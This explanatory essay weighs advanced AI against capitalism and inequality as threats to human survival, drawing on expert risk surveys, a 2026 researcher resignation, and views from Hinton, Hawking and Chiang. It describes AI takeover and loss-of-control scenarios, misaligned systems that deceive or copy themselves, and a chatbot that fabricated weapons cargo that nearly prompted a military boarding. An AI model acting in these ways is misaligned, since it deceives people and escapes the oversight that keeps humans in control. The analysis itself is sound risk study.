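# Advanced AI, economic inequality and capitalism as threats to human survival

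## What does it mean to compare AI with inequality and capitalism as threats to survival?

Research on threats to human survival developed around single dangers, such as an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Researchers have counted advanced artificial intelligence among these dangers for more than twenty years, and many now rank it at or near the top. Critics have blamed economic inequality and capitalism for poverty, war and environmental damage since the nineteenth century, but usually without claiming that they could cause human extinction. Some writers now do claim this, or claim that the danger from AI is really a danger from the economy that produces it. The threats are hard to compare because an AI system and an economic system are different kinds of thing, and both can contribute to the same disaster.

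### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and in particular a system that improves itself faster than anyone can supervise it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years. Making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend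 is an unsolved problem, known as alignment, and Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve it for superintelligence. Both men said that current models pose no threat of extinction.

Coxon's complaint was partly about economics. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were in "a race to get there first", and that a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He told Axios, in remarks reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor (he had been there only four months). He worried that people would cut corners later, as the pressure grew.

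Several replies from the political left focused on the economic threat. The journalist Jonathan Cook takes superintelligence seriously. He expects it would care about people roughly as much as people care about ants, and he rejects the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch. But he writes that the issue "may turn out to be a red herring". If history is any guide, he argues, the likelier danger is a billionaire class that has shown it can wreck societies and the planet without AI, and that can do more damage with even today's "dumb" AI. His evidence is the financial crash of 2008, the breakdown of ecosystems and a run of recent wars. These did terrible harm, but none came close to killing everyone, and past events are a poor guide to a technology with no track record. They are better evidence that powerful people often cause disasters than that billionaires threaten human survival more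 than AI does.

Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, also blames people, saying the greatest risk comes from "the military-contracting capitalists" behind the technology. *The silent bomb*, published in the socialist journal Links, instead places the core of the problem in "the structure of ownership and competition". Better executives would help if the problem is the character of a few people, but if it is structural, a well-meaning executive faces the same choice as an unscrupulous one, because a company that slows down alone loses to the others.

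Other replies changed the subject from extinction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* opens with the question of why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the human future, whether or not AI kills everyone. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), called the extinction debate in many ways beside the point, because AI already does grave harm. He retold a CNN report that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme, and military aircraft had taken off to support a boarding before officials noticed the error and stopped the operation. Marcetic blames error-ridden technology and the rush to use it more than he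 blames billionaires. Mark O'Connell, in The Irish Times, does not believe the extinction story but finds a "poetic truth" in it, as a metaphor for what capitalism does to people.

The two sides were mostly answering different questions, so their claims could all be true together. Coxon and Hubinger forecast whether everyone will die. Cook made a claim about who is likelier to do great damage, and Marcetic made one about harm that has already happened.

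### What counts as a catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, offer the death of 10% of the population as a rough marker. Societal collapse, a rapid and lasting loss of a society's population, political order or economic complexity, falls between the two and could end in recovery or extinction. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that survivors might be unable to industrialise again, because earlier generations have burnt most of the easily reached fuel, and that small, scattered groups can die out once their numbers fall too low. A disaster could therefore eventually lead to extinction even if the Earth remained habitable, though they concede that any reasoning about such a world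 is speculative.

Existential catastrophe, the harder term, covers both extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. For AI and the economy, the most important example is lasting disempowerment, in which people lose their say over the future. This could happen through a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It could also happen through power concentration, in which economic, political or military power ends up in very few hands, or through gradual disempowerment, in which institutions slowly stop depending on people because AI does the work instead.

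The idea of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described it as a risk that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the word "potential" brings in contested values. In Bostrom's later work, humanity's potential includes reaching "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp argue that, by this definition, if humans lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but never made another major technological advance, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everybody soon. They suspect most people would find it strange to equate the two.

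Cremer and Kemp trace it to three beliefs that the field's founders held together. The first is transhumanism, the view that there is value in humans becoming something beyond human. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that the best world has the largest sum of well-being, however many people share it. The third is strong longtermism, the view that a choice's effects on the far future can outweigh its effects on anyone alive today. Few people hold all three beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp think it unwise and undemocratic for a small, well-funded group to define the worst outcome for everybody. They want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are good.

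If a few thousand owners of AI systems ruled everyone else forever but nobody died as a result, whether this threatened survival would depend on how survival is defined. If only extinction counts, it would not be a threat to survival, and inequality would fall far down the list of threats. If a permanent loss of prospects counts, it may be among the worst things that could happen. Although Cremer and Kemp's remedy comes from a critique of elites, it would move permanent rule by an elite out of the study of catastrophe and into the ethics of good and bad societies. Keeping lasting disempowerment in the definition avoids this, and does not require anyone to believe that humanity must settle the galaxy. It still involves a value judgement, as any comparison between extinction and a permanent loss of freedom probably must.

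### Capitalism, inequality and competition

Cook's billionaires and the "structure of ownership and competition" in Links involve at least three things that people in the dispute treat as one. Capitalism is an economy in which most productive assets are privately owned and firms compete for profit in markets. Economic inequality is unequal income or wealth, within countries or between them. Competitive pressure is the disadvantage that a firm or a state faces if it is more careful than its rivals. The three often occur together, but each also occurs without the others.

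Inequality is much older than capitalism. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* contains estimates of world income back to 1820, when many Russian peasants were still serfs and factories were new almost everywhere. The richest tenth of people already received 50% of the world's income then, and the poorest half received 14%. In 2025 the figures were 53% and 8%. As capitalism spread across the world over those two centuries, the poorest half ended up with a smaller share of a much larger total.

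Capitalist countries also differ greatly in how unequal they are. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the United States is more unequal than other high-income countries, and that taxes and benefits cut the income gap by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania. All of these economies are capitalist, so a government can evidently reduce inequality substantially while keeping private ownership.

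Competitive pressure does not require private firms or rich owners. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, yet it raced the United States to build nuclear weapons for four decades. Conversely, a capitalist industry can lose much of the pressure to skimp on safety when one rule binds every firm in it. Airlines still compete over fares, but none can save money by flying uncertified aircraft, so using certified aircraft does not put any of them at a disadvantage.

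A writer who calls "capitalism" the danger may mean any of these, and the remedies have little in common. A wealth tax, for example, would not stop an AI race between the American and Chinese governments. A treaty could end that race, but it might not reduce inequality.

On inequality itself, at least, there are good numbers. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues put the position in 2025 as follows, with income counted before taxes and most transfers:

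| Group of the world's people | Share of income | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 53% | 75% |
| Middle 40% | 38% | 23% |
| Poorest 50% | 8% | 2% |

About 56,000 adults, the richest 0.001%, own roughly 6% of all personal wealth, three times what the poorest half of humanity owns. Their share was just under 4% in 1995. The trend in income is more mixed. In the World Inequality Lab's series, the poorest half received 6% of world income in 1980 and 8% in 2025. Its income per adult has grown faster than the average since 1980, while the groups in the middle fell behind. Whether inequality is rising therefore depends on whose income or wealth is measured. Another measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. AI could affect this measure most directly if machines took over paid work.

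These figures describe how unequal the world is. Showing that this inequality threatens human survival also requires a clearly specified causal claim.

### Hazards and risk factors

A hazard is something that could itself cause a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an AI system out of control. A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of catastrophe from one or more hazards without being the direct cause. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea of risk factors to the study of existential risk in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The usual example is a war between great powers, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes from Ord. Such a war might well not threaten the species by itself, but it makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely and gives governments a reason to develop worse weapons.

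Smoking is a familiar case of the same thing in medicine. Nobody's death certificate gives "cigarettes" as the organ that failed, and yet doctors can estimate how many deaths would not have happened without them. Ord's measure for a risk factor has the same logic:

contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe | factor as it is) − P(catastrophe | factor at its lowest feasible level)

The vertical bar means "given". The result is the chance of catastrophe in the world as it stands minus the chance in a world where the factor is as low as people could actually get it.

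The measure is very useful here because it puts inequality and capitalism on the same scale as any other hazard. We can at least imagine the lowest feasible level of inequality, since some rich countries are already much more equal than others, but the lowest feasible level of capitalism is far from obvious. Anyone who calls capitalism a threat to survival has to say what world they are comparing it with. The alternative to a capitalist economy is some other economy with dangers of its own, and those can be large, as the Soviet arsenal shows. Capitalism's contribution to the risk could even be negative, if the wealth and inventions of market economies protect people (through vaccines, for example) more than those economies endanger them.

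AI belongs on both sides of the distinction. The system Coxon fears, which outwits the people in charge of it, would itself be a hazard. The chatbot in Marcetic's story could not have killed anyone directly. The hazard in that episode was a war between two nuclear powers, which faulty software briefly made more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described many indirect routes like this. Social media algorithms that spread falsehoods can weaken the public response to a pandemic, surveillance tools can help a repressive government stay in power, and an arms race over AI can draw money and attention away from other dangers. The arms race can also lead developers to skimp on safety, so present AI can make future AI more dangerous.

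The position paper establishes that AI could threaten human survival without superintelligence, but not how likely this is. It deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI, so it doesn't show AI's net effect on survival. Still, it means that "the danger from AI" includes at least two risks, one that depends on superintelligence and one that doesn't. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy therefore hasn't shown that AI poses no threat to survival.

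Arnscheidt and colleagues trace climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI to what they call the global system, the worldwide web of economic, political and social relations. An asteroid, by contrast, comes from outside it. How much damage a hazard does depends on vulnerability, meaning the properties of a society that increase or reduce the damage. They borrow the image of a hundred ladders against a wall to describe a world economy in which every region depends on every other. Tying the ladders together makes each much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Their rule of thumb is that humanity faces global catastrophic "risk – not risks", with many contributors to one total.

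Their account also helps with the dispute between those who blame billionaires and those who blame structures. They hold that both are right about fossil fuels, because a small number of companies do the extracting within a system that makes it very profitable. Similarly, they see the AI race as driven by economic and geopolitical forces. This gives a good deal of support to the view that competition generates danger, but less to the view that inequality does. They name three growing sources of vulnerability, which are interconnection, a loss of diversity (in crops and suppliers, for instance) and dependence on complex technology, but they do not include economic inequality. They also grant that talk of a "system" can hide the fact that some parts of it contribute far more than others, and their framework for thinking about these risks does not estimate how large any contribution is.

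### A worked example

What happens to the question "which is greater?" when hazards and risk factors are both in play is easiest to see with numbers. The numbers in this example are invented and have no evidence behind them. Suppose that over some period the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 8% if developers race each other and 4% if they do not. Suppose that the chance from everything else is 2% with high inequality and 1% with low inequality. Treat the risks as additive. (If they are independent the true total is 9.84% and not 10%, because both catastrophes might happen, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

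| World | AI risk | Other risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, high inequality (the world as it is) | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| No racing, high inequality | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Racing, low inequality | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| No racing, low inequality | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| No AI, high inequality | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| No AI, low inequality | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Removing AI lowers the total risk from 10% to 2%, a reduction of 8 points. Removing racing and high inequality together lowers it to 5%, a reduction of 5 points. These reductions add up to 13 points, more than the original 10, so some of the same risk is counted in both, and 8 and 5 can't be treated as separate shares of the total.

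The extra comes from double counting. Four of the ten points come from catastrophes that need both AI and racing, so removing either one would prevent them, and they count towards both savings. Doing everything at once saves 9 points (8 plus 5, minus the 4 counted twice) and leaves the 1% unrelated to AI, racing or high inequality. Similarly, if a fire needs both a spark and dry timber, removing either would prevent it, but removing both still prevents only one fire.

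The shares of blame therefore do not have to sum to 100%. AI can account for 80% of the risk while the economy accounts for half. The order of subtraction also matters. If developers stop racing first, removing AI then reduces the risk by only 4 points. If AI is removed first, ending the race reduces it by nothing, because there is nothing left to race for. Splitting the shared 4 points equally would give AI 6 and the economic factors 3, but that is an accounting convention, and no fact about the world makes it the right one.

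The example so far has been unfair to the economic factors because it compares the complete removal of AI, which may not be possible, with economic changes that might be. Ord's measure uses the lowest feasible level. Suppose that AI is here to stay and that the best safety research could halve its risk. That would lower the total risk by 4 points if the race continued. Ending racing and high inequality would still lower it by 5. The economic factors now come out ahead because the feasible options have changed, even though the dangers are the same and AI is still the direct cause of eight in ten catastrophes.

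The question "Which is greater?" is therefore incomplete until someone says what they would change and how far they could change it. A person can consistently believe that AI is the likeliest direct cause of an existential catastrophe and that the best way to prevent one is to change the conditions under which companies build it. The remaining dispute is largely over one number, the 4% risk from AI that remains when nobody is racing. If the true figure is close to zero, the writer in Links is right about where the core of the problem lies. If ending the race would reduce the risk only from 8% to 7%, the alignment problem would be nearly as dangerous under any economic system and would need its own solution.

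## How large do experts think each danger is?

The percentages in the worked example are invented, and no measurements exist to replace them. The only available estimates are opinions, mostly from AI researchers and forecasters. Some give the probability of a costly disaster, some of the death of a tenth of humanity, and some of the death of everyone, so an estimate means little unless the reader knows which outcome it refers to.

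### A ranking of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds and sees everyone's answers and reasons between rounds. This lets people who misread a question correct themselves, and the anonymity keeps them from deferring to well-known experts. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished all of them.

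Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify those efforts, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

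These are the average chances of catastrophic harm that the experts gave for the risks closest to the dispute:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% |

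"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems can deceive people, design weapons, hack computers or copy themselves, whether a person misuses these abilities or the system acts on its own. "Misalignment" covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. Its 17% is the 9% in the right-hand column plus the 8 points that mitigations removed. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

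Mitigations change the order. Competitive dynamics falls by about 10 points, to 7%. Power centralization falls by only about 7, to 11%, which leaves it level with inequality, above misalignment and just below dangerous capabilities. One panellist called power centralization stubborn because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". This gives some support to people who worry more about the owners of AI than about the machines, but the support is weaker than it looks, because risks that started higher had further to fall and because the panel rated only inequality that AI causes, not the inequality that already exists.

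These figures are estimates of catastrophic harm, not of extinction. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as a total surveillance state or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The financial threshold is low for the industry. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon, puts this year's investment by the largest cloud companies at around $800 billion, about eight times the threshold. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds aren't equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The 18% for power centralization could therefore refer to anything from a large financial loss to lasting disempowerment.

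The threshold greatly affects the estimates. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the mark at 800 million deaths, where estimates for AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The top of that range is about one-sixtieth of 21.5%. Adding up the 24 risks would not give a valid total, because they overlap and one disaster could set off several of them.

### Estimates of extinction

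Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* were for years the usual starting point. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, and at 1 in 6 from all causes together. These figures were one philosopher's rounded judgements, and they include catastrophes other than extinction.

Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about extinction alone in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they ran in 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of argument between the participants hardly narrowed the gap. Both groups finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence of how either would judge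 today's systems.

A larger survey in 2023 asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

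Some people who work or have worked at AI companies give higher estimates. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Two other figures often cited alongside these are not strictly about extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% for AI turning out "catastrophic" and the 10–25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario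 Amodei, gave for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

Hubinger's 10% looks like Ord's, but it covers a tenth of the time. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance over a century would be

1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 ≈ 65%

The reverse calculation converts the tournament experts' 3% risk by 2100 into about 0.4% per decade, roughly one twenty-fifth of Hubinger's figure. This assumes that the risk is constant, which nobody really expects. It should be low until someone builds a system that could overpower people, and Hubinger thinks current models can't. Two people could agree completely about how dangerous superintelligence will be, yet give very different figures for the next ten years because one expects it by 2035 and the other in 2090.

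### AI beside nuclear war and climate change

The questions differ so much that the only fair way to rank AI against other hazards is to compare figures the same people gave for the same outcome. Ord and the tournament both provide such figures, but only Ord has a separate one for climate change.

| Who estimated | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
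| Tournament experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | – |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% | – |
| Tournament experts | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 8% | – |
| Superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | – |

All of them ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Both groups in the tournament thought it about five times likelier than nuclear war to kill everyone, though they disagreed about the size of both risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the likelier cause of a global catastrophe. These rankings are consistent because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors far from the targets, whereas an AI system with some reason to remove people could go on to kill the survivors too.

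A later survey suggests that the ranking also depends on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts to suppose that AI advances rapidly up to 2030. The median expert then put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, where a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. AI made up about two-thirds of the total risk in this scenario, but only about 30% if progress is slow.

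### Why there is no figure for capitalism or inequality

None of these surveys includes an estimate for capitalism, or for economic inequality beyond what AI adds to it, and no comparable estimate seems to exist elsewhere. The closest category to capitalism is perhaps "competitive dynamics" in the Delphi study, but it covers races between states as well as between firms.

One reason is that nobody has agreed on what counts as zero capitalism or zero inequality. A forecaster can imagine a century without a nuclear war much more easily than a century without capitalism. Inequality has a clearer scale, but the forecaster would still need to know whether to imagine Denmark's level or perfect equality.

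The other reason is that both are risk factors. That makes an estimate harder, but Ord made one for war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if everyone knew that no such war would happen this century. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1% he gave to nuclear war as a direct cause. A sensible estimate for inequality would require evidence on how inequality affects each hazard, and then a guess about the hazard itself.

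Ord's figures limit how much inequality could contribute through dangers other than AI. He attributes about 10 of his roughly 17 percentage points of risk to AI, which leaves about 7 for everything else. Even if inequality were behind all of that remainder, including every engineered plague and nuclear war, it would contribute less than AI does. On these numbers, inequality could match AI only by making AI itself more dangerous. The limit is much looser for someone who expects slow progress in AI, since other causes then make up most of the total.

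Poverty, on the other hand, kills people now, and there are good statistics on it. The United Nations' child mortality group estimates that 4.8 million children died before the age of five in 2023, most of them from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. Poverty doesn't explain all of these deaths, and it isn't the same as inequality, but children in rich countries seldom die from such causes. The Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe is 1 million deaths, and deaths of children under five reach that number about every eleven weeks.

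Child deaths at the 2023 rate still do not threaten the species. Five years at that rate would mean 24 million deaths, about 0.3% of humanity, while the world's population went on growing. Whether poverty or AI ranks as the greater danger depends on what one counts. If 8 billion people each face the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of dying in an AI extinction by 2100, the expected number of deaths is about 30 million, which child deaths at the 2023 rate would pass in a little over six years. With the experts' 3% risk, it would take fifty years. A person can reasonably put poverty first on these grounds, which leave out everyone not yet born, without claiming that it could end humanity.

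### How far to trust the numbers

People who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer surveys about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues admit that volunteers for their panel may be more concerned than other experts, and that rating only their own field may add to this. Of the 826 people they could track through direct invitations and referrals, 20% completed the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much selection can matter. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question that had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers.

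The 2023 survey has this problem too. Its organisers invited about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the danger for granted. Nobody knows what the others who didn't take part believe, so selection could have made the typical estimate much too high. But even if they all think the risk is negligible, roughly one invited researcher in twenty would still put it at 10% or more, because about 14% took part and at least 38% of those gave such an estimate.

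Money is another reason for suspicion. Weldon notes that cynics can see why AI companies might talk up the power of their technology before they sell shares to the public. Hubinger works for one of these companies, and his figure deserves some discount for that, although it isn't obvious in which direction: "our product may kill you" also invites regulators. The suspicion explains much less about the outsiders. Ord published his estimate in 2020, long before any of these share sales were in prospect. Only nine of the Delphi panellists worked at a leading AI company, about 4% of those who named an employer. (An Australian bank funded that study and reviewed its design, but had no say over the results.)

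A deeper problem is that there are no past cases of human extinction to learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even the best-informed experts have no track record of forecasting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Their answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, asking about the full automation of labour rather than human-level machine intelligence shifted the median date by more than 69 years. Superforecasters do have a track record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years, so it is hard to say whether 3% or 0.38% deserves more trust.

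*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the 2023 survey's question. The median was 10%, and nine in ten answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. But the models were trained on much the same text, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond what people had already written.

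Without a track record, the range of estimates should be wider in both directions, and the difference between 5% and 10% isn't reliable. None of this shows that the risk is small. Even the lowest estimate in the table for extinction from AI, 0.38%, is about 1 in 260.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to the whole exercise. Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling how people, firms and states interact, starts from a standard formula:

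risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is the value of what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the hazard would damage it. He complains that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard. In one popular story, AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone. The hazard in that story is the virus, and virologists know more than AI researchers about whether such a virus is possible. If it is, somebody might eventually make it without AI, and the sensible response is to spend more on public health. He says the same of AI and nuclear weapons. The exposure also shifts, because "similarly bad outcomes" includes domination by machines, which is a different loss from extinction.

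Benthall is right about expertise, since an AI researcher who gives a figure for extinction is also guessing about biology, military command systems and how well societies hold together. His argument about timing is weaker. If AI makes a lethal virus possible twenty years sooner, the virus may arrive before the vaccines and monitoring that would have stopped it. If AI lets a thousand times as many people try to make one, the chance that someone succeeds goes up. AI would then be a risk factor for pandemics, and we can ask how much it adds to the risk.

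The stories about viruses and warheads also leave out what Hubinger and Coxon fear most, a system that finds its own way to overcome the people in charge of it. Nobody can name the weapon in advance, because the system would choose it. Benthall considers this possibility and asks what such a system would cost to run, who would pay, and whether people could sabotage its supply of power and parts. The surveys don't answer these questions, but the Delphi study separates misuse from misalignment and attaches a scale of harm to each, which provides some of the precision he wants. His objection applies more strongly to capitalism, which is a vaguer hazard than AI and has a less certain route to extinction.

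## Is the danger from AI really a danger from capitalism?

Capitalism may be too vague to count as a hazard, but it could still be the greater danger if it is the real cause of the catastrophe that people fear from AI. A better economy would then make AI safe without separate work on AI. People who hold this view often cite Stephen Hawking, Ted Chiang and Geoffrey Hinton. All three criticized capitalism or the owners of machines, but Hawking and Hinton also warned that AI could destroy humanity whoever owns it.

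### Hawking, Chiang and Hinton

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered a Reddit user who had asked whether machines would put large numbers of people out of work. Hawking said that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome depends on how people share the wealth. Everyone could live in luxury, or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobby against redistribution. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome. HuffPost reported his answer under the headline *Stephen Hawking Says We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots*.

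The headline is half right. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted Hawking's answers about AI, and none of them contains the word "capitalism". The headline's "not robots" is wrong, because Hawking said in another answer from the same session that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". He wrote that a superintelligent system would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if its goals differed from theirs. He compared this to somebody who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam. Hawking described one danger that depends on who owns the machines and another that doesn't, and only the second is an obvious route to extinction.

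The science fiction writer Ted Chiang comes much closer to saying that there is only one danger. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes his view that most fears of technology are really fears "about how capitalism will use technology". His example, which Downes picks out in *Ted Chiang*, is unemployment. A machine doesn't require anyone to lose a job, but a company that wants to reduce its costs will lay people off. The argument is strong for jobs. If a machine halves the work in a factory, the owner can dismiss half the staff, or everyone can work half the hours for the same pay.

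Chiang had already applied the idea to extinction in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, *The Real Danger to Civilization Isn't AI. It's Runaway Capitalism*. He discussed an imaginary AI whose only task is to pick strawberries, and which ruins the world to pick more. It grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, which, Chiang observed, is what every technology start-up would like to do. He concluded that the executives who fear such a machine have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He also doubts that an AI could endlessly design better versions of itself, as many accounts of superintelligence assume.

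A 2023 article in The Nation concludes that "Silicon Valley, not AI, is the existential risk to humanity". It describes an industry that is hostile to democracy, makes money from surveillance and weapons, and is beyond the reach of ordinary regulation. It treats the warnings about extinction as marketing, and asks why Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, threatened to leave the European Union over its AI rules if he thought AI was so dangerous. That is a fair question, but Altman's sincerity has no bearing on what a superintelligent system would do. The article lists serious harms, such as spyware and software for deporting migrants, but doesn't explain how they would lead to extinction.

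Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, told the Financial Times in 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment and a huge rise in profits. Ma (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment*, quotes him as saying, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." Hinton's reasoning is similar to Chiang's. He expects medicine to avoid these job losses, because if doctors became five times as efficient, people would use five times as much health care. In other fields, he expects employers to use the gain in efficiency to cut staff.

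Hinton has consistently treated loss of control as separate from the dangers he blames on capitalism. In a PBS interview after he left Google in 2023, he listed several risks that other people talk about, including the worry that AI "might just help the rich", then said he wanted to discuss "a different risk", that superintelligent AI would take control from people. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him making the same division more recently. He said that most of the risks, and all the short-term ones, come from people who misuse AI, while the others come from AI "getting super smart and understanding it doesn't need us".

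He does think the profit motive makes this second danger worse. In *Banquet speech*, Hinton (2024) said at the Nobel ceremony that if companies chasing short-term profits create beings more intelligent than people, "our safety will not be the top priority". Fortune reports that he thinks an AI takeover becomes more likely if the world keeps treating AI as a way to make money. In November 2026 he said that Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk understand the risks and would "rather have the money". Hinton blames capitalism for the unemployment, and regards it as one contributor to a loss of control that could also happen without it.

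### The corporation as a misaligned machine

Chiang's argument depends on a likeness between AI and companies, which other writers have developed further. The best-known story about a dangerous AI is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a system told to make paperclips that turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. In December 2017 the novelist Charlie Stross argued at a hackers' congress in Leipzig that people have been building something like this for a long time. According to Boing Boing (2017), he called corporations "slow AIs", machines that optimise one kind of growth above any moral consideration. Like Chiang, he thought that billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting a fear of their own businesses onto computers. In *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, Mishra (2025) recommends the comparison to people who work in education.

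Companies and AI systems are alike in that both pursue proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for things that are harder to measure. Profit is a fairly good proxy for usefulness when customers know what they are buying and the seller pays all the costs. It becomes a bad one when a factory can dump its waste in a river for free, because dumping raises the factory's profit while reducing its contribution to human welfare. The harder the factory's managers work to increase profit, the wider this gap becomes.

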